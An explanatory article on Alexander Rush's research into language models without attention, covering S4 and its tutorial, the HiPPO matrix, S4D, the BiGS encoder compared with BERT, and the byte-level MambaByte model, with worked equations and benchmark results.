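# Alexander Rush's research on language models without attention

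## Attention, state space models and The Annotated S4

Alexander "Sasha" Rush is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the use of computers to handle human language. In 2022 he was an associate professor at Cornell Tech in New York and a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that maintains widely used open-source software for machine learning. Around that time he began to explore whether a language model needs attention, a question he pursued through a tutorial, two models and a public bet. Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the type of neural network that has dominated language modelling since shortly after its introduction in 2017. Transformers alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each position of the text separately.

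Rush's doubts had to do with hardware. Graphics processors multiply large matrices extremely fast, and attention consists largely of such multiplications. He told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that it "would be a real coincidence" if the architecture that runs fastest were also the smartest. The transformer might have succeeded because it scales conveniently, rather than because it is especially suited to language. That possibility is a reason to look for alternatives, though it is not evidence that a good one exists. Rush became interested in S4, which prompted the wager. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) had built this model from a classical tool of control engineering and described it in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*.

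### What attention computes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers (a vector). Attention lets each position in the sequence draw information from the others. From the vector at each position, the layer computes three new ones by multiplying with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key at every position j. The result is a score for how relevant j is to i. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output at i is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a key, the whole operation is

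softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

The weights depend on what the tokens are. A pronoun can put most of its weight on the noun it refers to, whether that noun is three or three hundred words back.

Attention computes a score for every pair of positions, so a sequence of L tokens requires L² scores. That is a million scores for 1,000 tokens and a hundred million for 10,000. In a model that generates text, each token is scored only against itself and earlier tokens, which roughly halves the count, but growth is still quadratic. All the scores can be computed at once, which is why transformers train so well on parallel hardware.

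Attention causes a different problem during generation, when a language model produces text one token at a time. The model compares the query at each new position with the key of every earlier position. Any earlier position could be important for a later query, so the model must keep the keys and values of its entire context. Memory use and the computation needed to produce the next token both grow with every token.

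Recurrent neural networks (RNNs), the standard language models before the transformer, avoid this. An RNN carries a hidden state of fixed size along the sequence, updates it at each token and discards the token. But each update can't start until the previous one finishes, so training is slow on hardware that relies on parallel computation for speed. S4 was attractive because it can run as an RNN during generation and still train in parallel.

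### From a differential equation to a kernel

Rush and Karamcheti (2022), in *The Annotated S4*, build the model up from its oldest component. A state space model (SSM) describes a system that takes in a signal u(t), holds an internal state x(t) and puts out a signal y(t):

x′(t) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)
y(t) = Cx(t)

The input and output are single numbers at each moment, and the state is a list of N numbers. The matrix A determines how the state changes by itself, B how the input enters it, and C how to read the output from it. A fourth term, Du, passes the input directly to the output, but the derivations omit it. SSMs originated outside machine learning. *Simplifying S4* (2022), a post by Hazy Research, the Stanford group behind S4, describes the SSM as a basic building block for generations of electrical engineers.

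The Annotated S4 uses a weight on a spring as its example. The input is the force on the weight, and the output is its position. The state holds two numbers, position and velocity. The first row of A describes how velocity changes position, and the second describes how the spring and friction change velocity. B describes how the force changes velocity, and C selects the position as the output. In a neural network, the matrices are learned by gradient descent rather than derived from physics, and the state comes to hold whatever helps the prediction.

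Text and pixels arrive in steps, so the continuous equations need a discrete form. A step size Δ fixes how much time passes between one input and the next. The crudest conversion assumes that the state moves in a straight line during each step, which gives Ā = I + ΔA and B̄ = ΔB, with I the identity matrix. S4 uses a more accurate rule, the bilinear method:

Ā = (I − Δ/2·A)⁻¹(I + Δ/2·A)
B̄ = (I − Δ/2·A)⁻¹ΔB

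In either case the differential equation turns into a recurrence:

xₖ = Āxₖ₋₁ + B̄uₖ
yₖ = Cxₖ

This is an RNN with an unusually simple update: it is linear, and it is the same at every step. Those two properties make it possible to unroll the recurrence. Starting from an empty state, the first output is CB̄u₀, the second is CĀB̄u₀ + CB̄u₁, and the third is CĀ²B̄u₀ + CĀB̄u₁ + CB̄u₂. An input's contribution depends only on how many steps ago it arrived. Every output is therefore a weighted sum of past inputs, with weights from a single list:

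K = (CB̄, CĀB̄, CĀ²B̄, …, CĀᴸ⁻¹B̄)

This list is the kernel, and sliding it along the input is a convolution, the operation that image-recognition networks use. The kernel here is as long as the sequence, while those networks typically have kernels a few pixels wide.

A small example shows that the two forms agree. Let the state be a single number, with Ā = 0.5 and B̄ = C = 1, and let the inputs be 1, 0, 2. The kernel is (1, 0.5, 0.25).

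| Step | Input | By the recurrence | By the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5 | 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 2 = 2.25 | 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25 |

Each row of the kernel column can be computed without the earlier rows, so a processor can fill in all the rows at the same time, which makes training parallel. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), a standard algorithm, also reduces a convolution over L steps from about L² operations to about L log L. Each row of the recurrence column uses only one earlier result, the previous state. After the third step, the model can discard all three inputs and keep only the number 2.25, so every step, even the ten-thousandth, takes the same amount of computation.

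This saving comes with a loss of information. In the same example, the inputs 0, 0, 2.25 would have led to the same state, so the model could not distinguish the two sequences afterwards. A larger state loses less, but any state of fixed size loses something. The kernel also ignores the content of the inputs. The input from two steps ago gets the weight 0.25 whatever it is, whereas attention would compute the weight from the input itself. Rush's later models address this second weakness, BiGS through gating and MambaByte through an update that depends on the input.

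### What to keep: the HiPPO matrix

An SSM with a randomly chosen A performs badly on long sequences because its kernel contains powers of Ā, which tend to vanish or explode. With Ā = 0.5, an input from twenty steps back has a weight of about one millionth, and the training signal that reaches it shrinks by the same factor.

S4 gets around this by starting from a particular matrix, which comes from a theory called HiPPO (high-order polynomial projection operators). The theory asks which A would make N numbers the best running summary of everything the system has received. In the version S4 uses, the N numbers are coefficients of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves of increasing complexity. Added together in those proportions, the curves approximately redraw the past input, more faithfully for the recent past than for the distant past. At each step the matrix updates the coefficients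 to take in the new input. With rows n and columns k counted from zero, its entries are

Aₙₖ = −√(2n+1)·√(2k+1) if n > k
Aₙₖ = −(n+1) if n = k
Aₙₖ = 0 if n < k

and for a state of four numbers it is

```
         ⎡ 1    0    0    0 ⎤
A  =  −  ⎢ √3   2    0    0 ⎥
         ⎢ √5   √15  3    0 ⎥
         ⎣ √7   √21  √35  4 ⎦
```

The minus sign keeps the state from growing at every step. The one-number example above corresponds to A = −2/3 and B = 4/3 with a step size of 1, for which the bilinear formula gives Ā = 0.5. With A = +2/3, the formula gives Ā = 2, and the state doubles at every step. The version of the tutorial on the blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference, omits the minus sign from both the formula and the function that builds the matrix. Its code for S4 proper then negates the matrix, so the finished model is right, but a reader who copies only the formula will get a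 system whose state grows without limit.

Rush and Karamcheti report that replacing a random matrix with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy on sequential MNIST from 50% to 98%. In this task, the model receives the 784 pixels of a small image of a handwritten digit one at a time and must name the digit. The 50% figure is doubtful. Gu and colleagues put it at 60%, and the experiment they refer to, in *Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers* (2021), used a different task, permuted MNIST, in which a fixed shuffle scrambles the order of the pixels. On that task, a random matrix reached 62% and a fixed HiPPO matrix reached 98.6%, a gain of about 37 points. The fixed HiPPO matrix reached 99.5% on the unshuffled task.

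Gu and colleagues later trained small SSMs from several starting matrices on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, again presented as sequences of pixels. When training could adjust A, every version learned to classify the training images perfectly. On images outside the training set, their accuracies differed by more than 15 points, and HiPPO's was the highest. So the models that started from random matrices had enough capacity but lacked a useful bias about the past.

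### Computing the kernel: S4 and S4D

The HiPPO matrix had already worked well in S4's predecessor, the model behind the MNIST figures, but that model needed too much computation and memory for general use. The obvious way to compute the kernel is to multiply by an N × N matrix L times, which takes on the order of N²L operations and NL units of memory. S4 introduced an algorithm that reduces both to roughly N + L.

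It begins by not computing the kernel directly. Treat the kernel's entries as the coefficients of a polynomial in a variable z. Because the entries involve successive powers of Ā, the polynomial is a geometric series, and it has a closed form:

C(I − Āᴸzᴸ)(I − Āz)⁻¹B̄

S4 evaluates this expression at the L complex numbers for which zᴸ = 1. At those points the first bracket no longer depends on z, so the model can learn its product with C directly. Each point then requires one matrix inverse instead of a long chain of matrix powers. The L values form the Fourier transform of the kernel, so an inverse FFT recovers the kernel.

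Inverting a matrix L times would still be slow, unless the matrix is diagonal, with zeros everywhere off its main diagonal. In that case the inverse reduces to a sum of N simple fractions, a form (the Cauchy kernel) for which numerical analysts have long had fast methods. The HiPPO matrix is not diagonal. A change of coordinates can make it diagonal, but involves numbers as large as 2 to the power 4N/3. For a state of 64 numbers this exceeds 10²⁵, and ordinary computer arithmetic loses all accuracy. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by showing that the HiPPO matrix equals a matrix that can be safely diagonalised minus a correction of rank one, meaning a product of one column and one row. An algebraic rule, the Woodbury identity, then gives the inverse as that of the diagonal part plus a small adjustment. The whole computation requires four sums of fractions at each point. At a layer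 width of 512, one training step took 4.75 milliseconds, compared with 140.7 for the predecessor, and memory use fell from 13,140 megabytes to 33.5.

This allowed S4 to handle very long sequences. On Path-X, a task from the Long Range Arena benchmark, a model receives an image as a string of 16,384 pixels and must decide whether a path joins two markers. Every earlier model had done no better than guessing. S4 scored 88% according to the paper's text and 96% according to its results table.

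Most of this machinery soon turned out to be dispensable. In March 2022 Ankit Gupta, Albert Gu and Jonathan Berant found that one could simply delete the rank-one correction, keep the diagonal part and lose almost nothing in accuracy. S4D, a further simplification, is the subject of a sequel to the tutorial by Gu, Karamcheti and Rush, in *Diagonal State Space Models*. When A is diagonal, the N numbers of the state evolve independently, and taking a power of the matrix means taking powers of N separate numbers. The kernel's weight for an input j steps back is then

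Kⱼ = Σₙ Cₙ Āₙʲ B̄ₙ

and the code needs two lines, one to write this sum and one to evaluate it for every j. The kernel also becomes easy to picture. Each term is a fading wave. The real part of the corresponding entry of A sets how quickly the wave fades, the imaginary part sets its frequency, and C determines how much of each wave goes into the mix.

The deletion is harmless because, by a theorem, the diagonal part alone comes to behave exactly like the full HiPPO matrix as N grows. This is not obvious, since the matrix was split into two parts only for computation. Gu, Karamcheti and Rush call the result a remarkable coincidence and show that it does not generalise, since removing the correction ruins performance for at least one other matrix with the same diagonal-plus-correction form. Full S4 also performs slightly better on some of the harder tasks. As of the post's October 2022 update,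 the only pure SSMs to have solved Path-X used the HiPPO matrix or its diagonal approximation, although a much simpler choice of waves did as well or better on several other tasks. The three recommend starting with the diagonal version.

### The tutorial as a piece of work

Rush and Sidd Karamcheti say they wrote *The Annotated S4* because colleagues had privately admitted that the model was hard to get a feel for. It follows the format of Rush's earlier, widely read *The Annotated Transformer*, which alternates explanatory text with working code, a style called literate programming. Rush told Potts that he took the name from *The Annotated Alice*, an edition of Lewis Carroll's story with commentary alongside. He also said that his posts tend to start as a large, difficult project from which he extracts the simplest interesting part. He did not think papers in general should adopt the format,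 since code goes out of date faster than mathematics.

The S4 tutorial places passages from the original paper next to code that implements them in JAX, a Python library for numerical computing. Short tests follow many of the steps. One test builds a random SSM, runs it as both a recurrence and a convolution, and checks that the outputs match, as in the worked example above but at a slightly larger scale. The complete model is about 200 lines of code. It differs from the paper's model in one respect, keeping the HiPPO matrix fixed instead of continuing to train it.

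A single SSM handles one stream of numbers, so a layer runs hundreds of them in parallel, each with its own parameters, then mixes their outputs and applies a nonlinear function. The network stacks several such layers. With four layers of width 256, Rush and Karamcheti got close to 99% accuracy on sequential MNIST. They then trained a six-layer model of about two million parameters to predict each pixel from those before it, and it could finish a handwritten digit from the first 300 pixels. A similar network completed sketches from QuickDraw, a collection of five million doodles, after a single pass through the data. In the last demonstration, a model took the start of a raw audio recording of a spoken digit and continued the waveform over a sequence of 6,400 steps. It trained on only about 3,000 recordings, and Rush and Karamcheti say they picked the better outputs.

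Other researchers began the S5 repository with much of the tutorial's JAX implementation, according to the project's own description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *S5*. S5 is a 2023 model that handles all of a layer's streams in one larger SSM.

The Annotated S4 named language among the areas where such models might go next, but none of its demonstrations involved text. Early evidence on language came from the S4 paper, in which Gu and colleagues replaced the attention layers of a strong transformer with S4 and trained the model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The S4 model reached 20.95, slightly behind the transformer's 20.51, with about 250 million parameters each. The best previous model without attention had reached 23.3. S4 also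 generated text about 60 times faster than the transformer. That ratio probably overstates S4's advantage, because the paper's comparison of computation assumes that attention reprocesses the whole context for every token, and a transformer that stores its keys and values avoids most of that work.

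## BiGS: matching BERT without attention

S4 had come within half a point of a transformer's perplexity at predicting the next token. But in 2022 most practical language processing relied on pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of unlabelled text and is then adapted to a particular task with far fewer labelled examples. Attention seemed essential to pretraining. In *Pretraining Without Attention*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2022) asked whether this was because of its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern it learns readily, or because it was computationally convenient. The team was Junxiong Wang, Jing Nathan Yan and Rush at Cornell, and Albert Gu, who had led the work on S4 and was then at DeepMind. They built a model without attention, the Bidirectional Gated SSM (BiGS), and compared it with BERT, the best-known pretrained transformer encoder.

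### BERT and the GLUE tests

Google researchers introduced BERT in 2018. It is an encoder, a model that converts each token of a finished text into a vector reflecting the words on both sides of it. Its main training task is to fill in gaps. Filling the gap in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", for instance, requires identifying "keys" as the subject rather than the nearer noun "cabinet". The original recipe selects 15% of the tokens in each passage, then replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token at every selected position. Aliane, Aliane and Semmar (2026) still followed this recipe for an Arabic encoder in *AraSSM*.

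Researchers fine-tune the model for a task by adding a small output layer and continuing training on labelled examples. Wang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on eight tasks from the GLUE collection. Three are inference tasks. MNLI and RTE test whether the model can tell if one text follows from another, and QNLI tests whether it can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question. Another three test how well it judges whether two sentences are close in meaning. SST-2 tests whether it can tell positive opinions from negative ones, and CoLA whether it can recognise grammatical sentences. Each score is out of 100. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, note that many people regard GLUE as saturated by the best models, though it remains a common test for small encoders.

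Models without attention had done much worse than BERT on these tasks. ELMo, a recurrent model from 2018, averaged 68.7. FNet, which replaces attention with a fixed Fourier transform, reached 92 to 97% of BERT's accuracy.

### Inside a BiGS layer

A BiGS layer receives one vector per token, with 1,024 numbers each in the full-size model, and normalises them to a common scale. Three learned matrices turn the result, X, into three sets of activations:

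V = σ(W₁X)
F = σ(W₂X)
B = σ(W₃ · flip(X))

Here σ is a smooth nonlinear function, and flip reverses the order of the tokens. F enters an SSM that carries information from left to right. B enters another SSM, which reads the reversed text and so carries information from right to left. The layer applies a further matrix to each output, restores the original order of the reversed one and multiplies the two element by element (⊗):

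P = W₄ · SSM(F) ⊗ flip(W₅ · SSM(B))

Multiplication of this kind is called gating, because each set of numbers controls how much of the other passes. At every position, P combines a summary of the text up to that token with a summary of the text from that token onwards. A second gate then brings in V, which depends only on the vector at the position itself:

U = σ(W₆P)
O = W₇(U ⊗ V)

An entry of V close to zero blocks the corresponding piece of context, and a large entry amplifies it. U and V are three times as wide as X, and this last stage does the job of a transformer's feed-forward layer. The layer then adds O to its original input and passes the sum to the next layer.

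Both SSMs are S4D models with a state of 64 numbers, and Wang and colleagues based their code on The Annotated S4. They simplified the S4 layer considerably by using a single kernel for all 1,024 parallel streams, which they found worked just as well as giving each stream its own. A BiGS layer moves information between positions with only two kernels, one forward and one backward. Together the two kernels contain 2L numbers for a text of L tokens, which comes to 256 per layer for the 128 tokens used in pretraining, and 5,888 across all 23 layers. After training, these numbers are the same for every text, whereas each of the several attention heads in a transformer layer computes L² new scores per text, or 16,384 for 128 tokens.

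With so few numbers, Wang and colleagues could plot the model's entire routing in one figure. Some kernels are local. One in layer 1 mostly picks up the next word, and one in layer 6 mostly picks up the preceding three. Others, in layers 14 and 17, pick up words much earlier or later in the text. Fine-tuning on MNLI, which requires comparing two sentences, left most local kernels unchanged and widened some of the long-range ones.

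### What a product can express

A fixed kernel adds up its inputs, so the effect of one word on the output cannot depend on another word. Suppose a model has to check whether a noun and a later verb agree in number, with +1 standing for singular and −1 for plural. At a position between the two words, the forward SSM delivers the noun's number and the backward SSM delivers the verb's.

| Noun | Verb | Agree? | Sum | Product |
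|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | 2 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | −2 | 1 |

The product is 1 when the words agree and −1 when they don't. With the sum, whatever the kernel's weights, the outputs for the two agreeing rows add up to zero, and so do those for the two disagreeing rows. Both agreeing rows therefore can't lie above both disagreeing ones, so no threshold on the sum separates the two cases.

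Gating isn't strictly necessary for this, since a later feed-forward layer could also detect agreement by testing whether the sum is large in magnitude. The product makes the comparison available immediately, at every position and in every stream. It is still less flexible than attention, because the kernels have already blended everything on each side according to distance before the multiplication.

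### The controlled comparison

Wang and colleagues crossed two designs of layer with two kinds of routing. One design was the ordinary transformer layer and the other the gated layer described above, and each could contain either attention or a pair of SSMs. All four models had about 350 million parameters, the size of the larger version of BERT. Because a gated layer has slightly more parameters, the gated SSM had 23 layers and the transformer-style models 24. The models learned from the same text, Wikipedia and books, with the same masked tokens, for either 11 billion or 29 billion tokens. These are the average GLUE scores:

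| Layer design | Routing | 11B tokens | 29B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (BERT) | Attention | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Transformer | SSM | 77.2 | 79.8 |
| Gated | Attention | 81.8 | 82.9 |
| Gated (BiGS) | SSM | 83.3 | 84.8 |

Replacing attention with SSMs lowered the score by about six points at 11 billion tokens, and adding gating recovered all of them. Adding gating to attention lowered its score by one to two points. This suggests that gating supplies something the SSM lacks and attention already has, rather than improving layers in general.

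BiGS and BERT had equal averages but differed on individual tasks. At 11 billion tokens, BiGS led by 4.6 points on CoLA, the grammar task, and trailed by 3 on RTE, a small inference task. Leaving out CoLA would put BERT ahead by about 0.7 points, or 0.4 at 29 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues also tuned BiGS more, considering four learning rates and several other settings, while for BERT they considered only two learning rates and otherwise followed an established recipe. The scores are better described as about equal than identical, but the result still holds because the gap to earlier attention-free models was far larger.

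A full training run of 97 billion tokens, closer to the 128 billion used for the original BERT, raised BiGS's score to 85.8. Wang and colleagues had no matching BERT run at this scale, so they compared BiGS with published results on GLUE's hidden test set. BiGS scored 83.0 there, the same as a BERT model fine-tuned by the same improved method. They list the original BERT's average as 79.6, but the task scores they give for it average 82.0.

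### Why the ungated model fell short

The ungated SSM's pretraining loss, which measures error on masked words, was similar to that of BiGS, but it did much worse after fine-tuning. For BERT, a lower pretraining loss comes with a predictable gain in accuracy on MNLI. BiGS followed the same relationship, but the ungated model scored lower than its loss would predict, with 78.4 on MNLI at 11 billion tokens against 82.6 for BiGS. This is a reason to be cautious about comparing architectures by prediction error alone, as with S4's result on WikiText-103. A model may be able to guess most masked words from their neighbours, but the inference tasks require it to match words across two sentences.

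Evidence from QNLI supports that reading. As the texts grew longer, the ungated model's accuracy dropped sharply, but BERT's and BiGS's did not. Wang and colleagues then chose examples on which BiGS and the ungated model gave the same answers, so that both started from 77.4% accuracy, and inserted distracting phrases between the two texts. The ungated model's accuracy fell to 69.7%, while BiGS's was almost unchanged at 77.7%. Wang and colleagues speculate that gating helps the model generalise to long-distance interactions. The test is consistent with this, but it doesn't show how the gates achieve it.

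BiGS also had an unexpected strength in grammar. One experiment tested whether a model chooses the right verb form when other nouns intervene, as "cabinet" does between "keys" and its verb. BiGS consistently beat BERT as the number of misleading nouns grew. A second experiment used hand-built sentences:

| Position of the verb or pronoun | BiGS | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | 88.6 | 84.8 |
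| Verb after an object relative clause | 89.9 | 85.1 |
| Verb inside an object relative clause | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| Reflexive pronoun in a sentential complement | 79.9 | 86.2 |

Of the ten types of subject–verb agreement, BiGS did better on six, BERT did better on two, and they tied on the other two. BERT won two of the three tests of reflexive pronouns such as "herself". Wang and colleagues suggest that reading in sequence may push BiGS towards something like a stack, a memory that stores an unfinished phrase so the model can return to it later, but they say this needs more experiments. The results at least suggest that the two models reach similar averages in different ways. Attention does have an inductive bias of its own, but BERT-level transfer does not depend on that bias.

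### Limits

The main comparison used passages of 128 tokens, a length at which attention takes little compute and a kernel only has to cover a short distance. Wang and colleagues extended BiGS to 512 tokens with a short period of extra training for SQuAD, which tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a passage. BiGS scored 89.5, above the 87.3 of a BERT model extended in the same way but below the 90.9 of a BERT model pretrained at 512 tokens. They did not pretrain a BiGS model at 512 tokens, so it is unclear whether the gap comes from the architecture or the training.

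They also extended a smaller BiGS model, with 119 million parameters, to 4,096 tokens. On multiple-choice questions about long articles it scored 32.8, against at most 26.8 for two transformer baselines. But it had already scored 32.3 with only 128 tokens, so the longer input explains little of the lead. On inference about contracts, the longer input raised the score from 68.7 to 71.4. That matched Longformer, a transformer designed for long documents, at the same length, but a BART model with 1,024 tokens of input reached 77.4. Preliminary trials on two other question-answering collections, WikiQA and TriviaQA, showed no direct benefit from SSMs.

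BiGS cannot generate text the way S4 can, because its backward SSM needs the words to the right, which do not exist yet when a model is writing. It therefore loses the benefit of S4's fixed amount of computation per generated token.

How much computation BiGS saves depends on the length of the input. For a forward and a backward pass, it needs slightly more arithmetic operations than BERT at 128 tokens (81 billion against 79 billion), 10% fewer at 1,024 and about 37% fewer at 4,096. The 128-token figures come from the paper's table and contradict its text, which gives BiGS the lower count there too. In practice, the two models ran at roughly the same speed, because existing software and hardware did not turn the lower count into shorter running times. Attention was therefore still more convenient, since processors already ran it well.

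### Later tests and descendants

Hwang, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), again including Gu, returned to the design in *Hydra*. They used selective SSMs, whose update depends on the current input, and compared several ways of combining the forward and backward directions in models of about 70 million parameters. Multiplying the outputs, as BiGS does, gave a GLUE average of 79.6. Adding them gave 80.6, concatenating them gave 81.1, and Hydra's own method reached 81.7. Multiplication may matter less once the SSM itself responds to content. In another experiment, they changed only how the model mixed positions. A fixed convolution scored 75.8, and a version whose weights depended on the input scored 77.7. Making the weights depend on the input also improved every other type of mixing they tried. Fixed routing was good enough to match BERT in 2022, but it was probably not the best a model without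 attention could do. At 112 million parameters, Hydra averaged 84.3, compared with 83.5 for a BERT of similar size.

The BiGS layer found some further use, for example in *CodeSSM* (2025), which applied it to program code. Rush next applied the idea to images. In *Diffusion Models Without Attention*, Yan, Gu and Rush (2023) built DiffuSSM, a diffusion model, which creates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. (This Gu is Jiatao Gu of Apple, not Albert Gu.) *SSM Meets Video Diffusion Models* (2024) describes it as the first diffusion model to incorporate SSMs. Its main rival, the transformer DiT, merges neighbouring points of the image into patches to limit the computation attention needs, which can lose detail. DiffuSSM instead runs gated forward and backward SSMs over every point of a compressed version of the image. The usual measure of quality is FID, the statistical distance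 between generated and real images, so lower is better. At 256 × 256 pixels, DiffuSSM scored 9.07 and DiT 9.62. With guidance, a technique that steers each image more strongly towards its label, DiffuSSM scored 2.28 and DiT 2.27. At 512 × 512, also with guidance, DiT was ahead, with 3.04 against 3.41. According to the paper's table, DiffuSSM used about 13% less total training computation at the smaller size and 20% less at the larger one, though the paper's text gives bigger reductions. The reductions in the table come entirely from training on fewer images, 660 million instead of 1,792 million at the smaller size. By the same figures, DiffuSSM needed more than twice as much computation per image as DiT.

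Most new text encoders of 2025 and 2026 still use attention, though often less of it. In ModernBERT, which Warner and colleagues released in December 2024, only every third layer lets all tokens attend to one another, and the rest use a window of 128 tokens. *EuroBERT* (2025) uses attention in all three sizes. *NeoMME* (Lac and Wu, 2026) restricts full attention to every sixth layer and the last one. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-Encoders* (July 2026) mix attention with short convolutions, and the smaller model processes 8,192 tokens on an ordinary CPU about 3.7 times as fast as the base version of ModernBERT. Encoders without attention remain rare. *Avey-B* (Acharya and Hammoud, 2026) beat ModernBERT at labelling individual words (93.6 against 92.8) and at document retrieval (78.5 against 72.5), but trailed on MNLI, a test of inference (83.6 against 86.7), and by 12 points on question answering. It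 is a borderline case, since every other layer weights tokens by how similar their contents are, much as attention does. The Arabic encoder of Aliane and colleagues is closer to BiGS, with forward and backward selective SSMs in every layer. It matched transformers of similar size on sentiment but fell behind them on inference. Both models had far less training than their strongest rivals, so their weakness at inference may not be due to the missing attention.

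## MambaByte: modelling raw bytes with a fixed-size memory

BiGS could not generate text, and its kernels weighted each word by its distance alone. Rush's next language model removed both limitations and also dropped subword tokens. *MambaByte* (Wang, Gangavarapu et al., 2024) applied Mamba, a newly published SSM, to raw bytes, the units in which computers store text. Tushaar Gangavarapu joined Wang, Yan and Rush, the Cornell members of the BiGS team.

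### Why bytes, and why they are hard for transformers

A subword model reads text through a vocabulary fixed before training. A common word such as "language" typically has its own entry. The misspelling "langauge" usually breaks into several fragments, and the model has to learn from examples that together they mean the same as "language". Capital letters, variant spellings and unusual word endings cause similar trouble. A byte model has only 256 possible symbols, and an English letter normally takes one byte, so a typo changes only a byte or two.

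The drawback of using bytes is that sequences become longer. In PG19, a collection of English books from before 1919, a subword covers about four bytes. Reading a passage as bytes therefore takes about 16 times as many attention scores as reading it as subwords, and about four times as many stored keys and values. The network's other layers also have to run about four times as often, even if attention is removed.

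MegaByte, a 2023 transformer by Lili Yu and colleagues, groups bytes into patches, usually of eight, to reduce the computation that attention requires. A large global model processes one vector per patch, and a smaller local model predicts the bytes inside it. For L bytes and patches of size p, the computation for attention grows as L²/p² + Lp, while Mamba's computation grows as L. But the patches have a fixed length, so their boundaries can fall in the middle of a word.

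### How Mamba chooses what to store

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, kept the SSM recurrence but made three of its parameters depend on the current input. If vₖ is the vector at position k, containing the inputs to all the parallel streams, then

Bₖ = W_B vₖ
Cₖ = W_C vₖ
Δₖ = softplus(W_Δ W_R vₖ)

The W matrices are learned, and softplus is a smooth function that keeps the step size positive. A stays the same at every position, but its discrete version, Āₖ = exp(ΔₖA), changes with the step size. A large Δ makes the old state fade and gives the new input more weight, while a small Δ leaves the state almost unchanged.

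The simplest case has a state of one number, with A = −1 and B = 1. The recurrence then becomes

xₖ = (1 − gₖ)xₖ₋₁ + gₖuₖ

where the gate gₖ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the input. Here are four steps with made-up gates, starting from an empty state:

| Step | Input | Gate | Update | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | x → 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | x → x | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | x → 0.5x + 1 | 3 |
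| 4 | 6 | 0.5 | x → 0.5x + 3 | 4.5 |

The model ignores the 9. If the gate stayed at 0, the model could hold the 4 for thousands of steps, whereas a fixed kernel would make the 4 fade at a preset rate.

The gates in BiGS act only after the kernel has mixed the inputs, so they cannot keep an input out of the state. Gu and Dao tested how much this matters with a task called selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens in order and ignore the filler scattered randomly among them. S4 scored 18.3% alone, about 57% with gates added around it, and 97.0% with no gates but with parameters that depend on the input. Mamba, which uses both, scored 99.8%.

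### Training without a kernel

Selection rules out the FFT convolution that made S4 fast to train. The weight of an input from two steps back is now CₖĀₖĀₖ₋₁B̄ₖ₋₂, which depends on the inputs in between as well as on the distance. Each position would need its own list of weights, so there is no single kernel to compute in advance.

Gu and Dao went back to the recurrence and computed it with a parallel scan. Each update in the table above has the form x → ax + b, and combining two such updates gives another of the same form. Steps 1 and 2 combine into x → 4. Steps 3 and 4 combine into x → 0.25x + 3.5, which a processor can compute without knowing the state after step 2. Applying the second result to the first gives 0.25 × 4 + 3.5 = 4.5, as before. With 8,192 positions, 13 rounds of pairing reduce the whole sequence to one update, and a similar number of rounds fills in the intermediate states.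 The method needs an update that is linear in the state, so it does not work for conventional RNNs.

A scan that runs in few rounds can still be slow, because the states take up many times as much memory as the layer's inputs. Graphics processors have a large, slow main memory and a small, fast one. Gu and Dao wrote a program that loads the parameters into the fast memory, runs the scan there and writes back only the outputs. When training needs the intermediate states again, the program recomputes them. According to *Mamba: The Easy Way* (2024), an introduction by Jack Cook, this program was faster than the best implementation of attention at every length tested, while a plain version of the scan was always slower.

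Cook refers readers who want the full technical account to Rush's tutorial, *Mamba: The Hard Way*, which builds the model in Triton, a language for programming graphics processors. In the project description, reproduced on ecosyste.ms, Rush calls the Triton version "still a lot slower" than Gu and Dao's program and asks readers for ideas.

Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, relies much less on the scan. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III* explains that Mamba-2 splits the sequence into chunks, does most of the computation within them by matrix multiplication, and uses a recurrence only to pass states between chunks. *Mamba-3 Part 1* reports that Mamba-2 trains two to eight times faster than Mamba and that most architectures have switched to it since mid-2024. Rush had suggested that transformers might owe their success to hardware that multiplies matrices quickly, and Mamba-2 benefits from the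 same hardware.

### Is the state large enough?

Wang and colleagues argue that Mamba should be able to model bytes without patches. A passage contains the same information whether it is split into 8,192 bytes or about 2,048 subwords, and Mamba's state is the same size in both cases, so if the state can summarise the subwords, it should also be able to summarise the bytes.

The largest fully tested MambaByte model has 972 million parameters and 48 layers of width 1,792, with 16 state numbers per stream. The paper's formula multiplies the layer count, the width and the state numbers per stream to get a memory of about 1.4 million numbers. The actual memory is twice that, about 2.75 million numbers, because each layer doubles its width before the SSM. That is 336 numbers for each byte of an 8,192-byte training passage.

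Two Mamba layers have about as many parameters as one transformer layer, so a transformer of similar size would have 24 layers of the same width. With standard attention, it would store a key and a value in every layer, or 86,016 numbers per token. These stored numbers would exceed the size of Mamba's entire state after 32 tokens.

| Memory after the same 8,192 bytes of text | Numbers stored |
|---|---|
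| MambaByte | 2.75 million |
| Transformer reading subwords | 176 million |
| Transformer reading bytes | 705 million |

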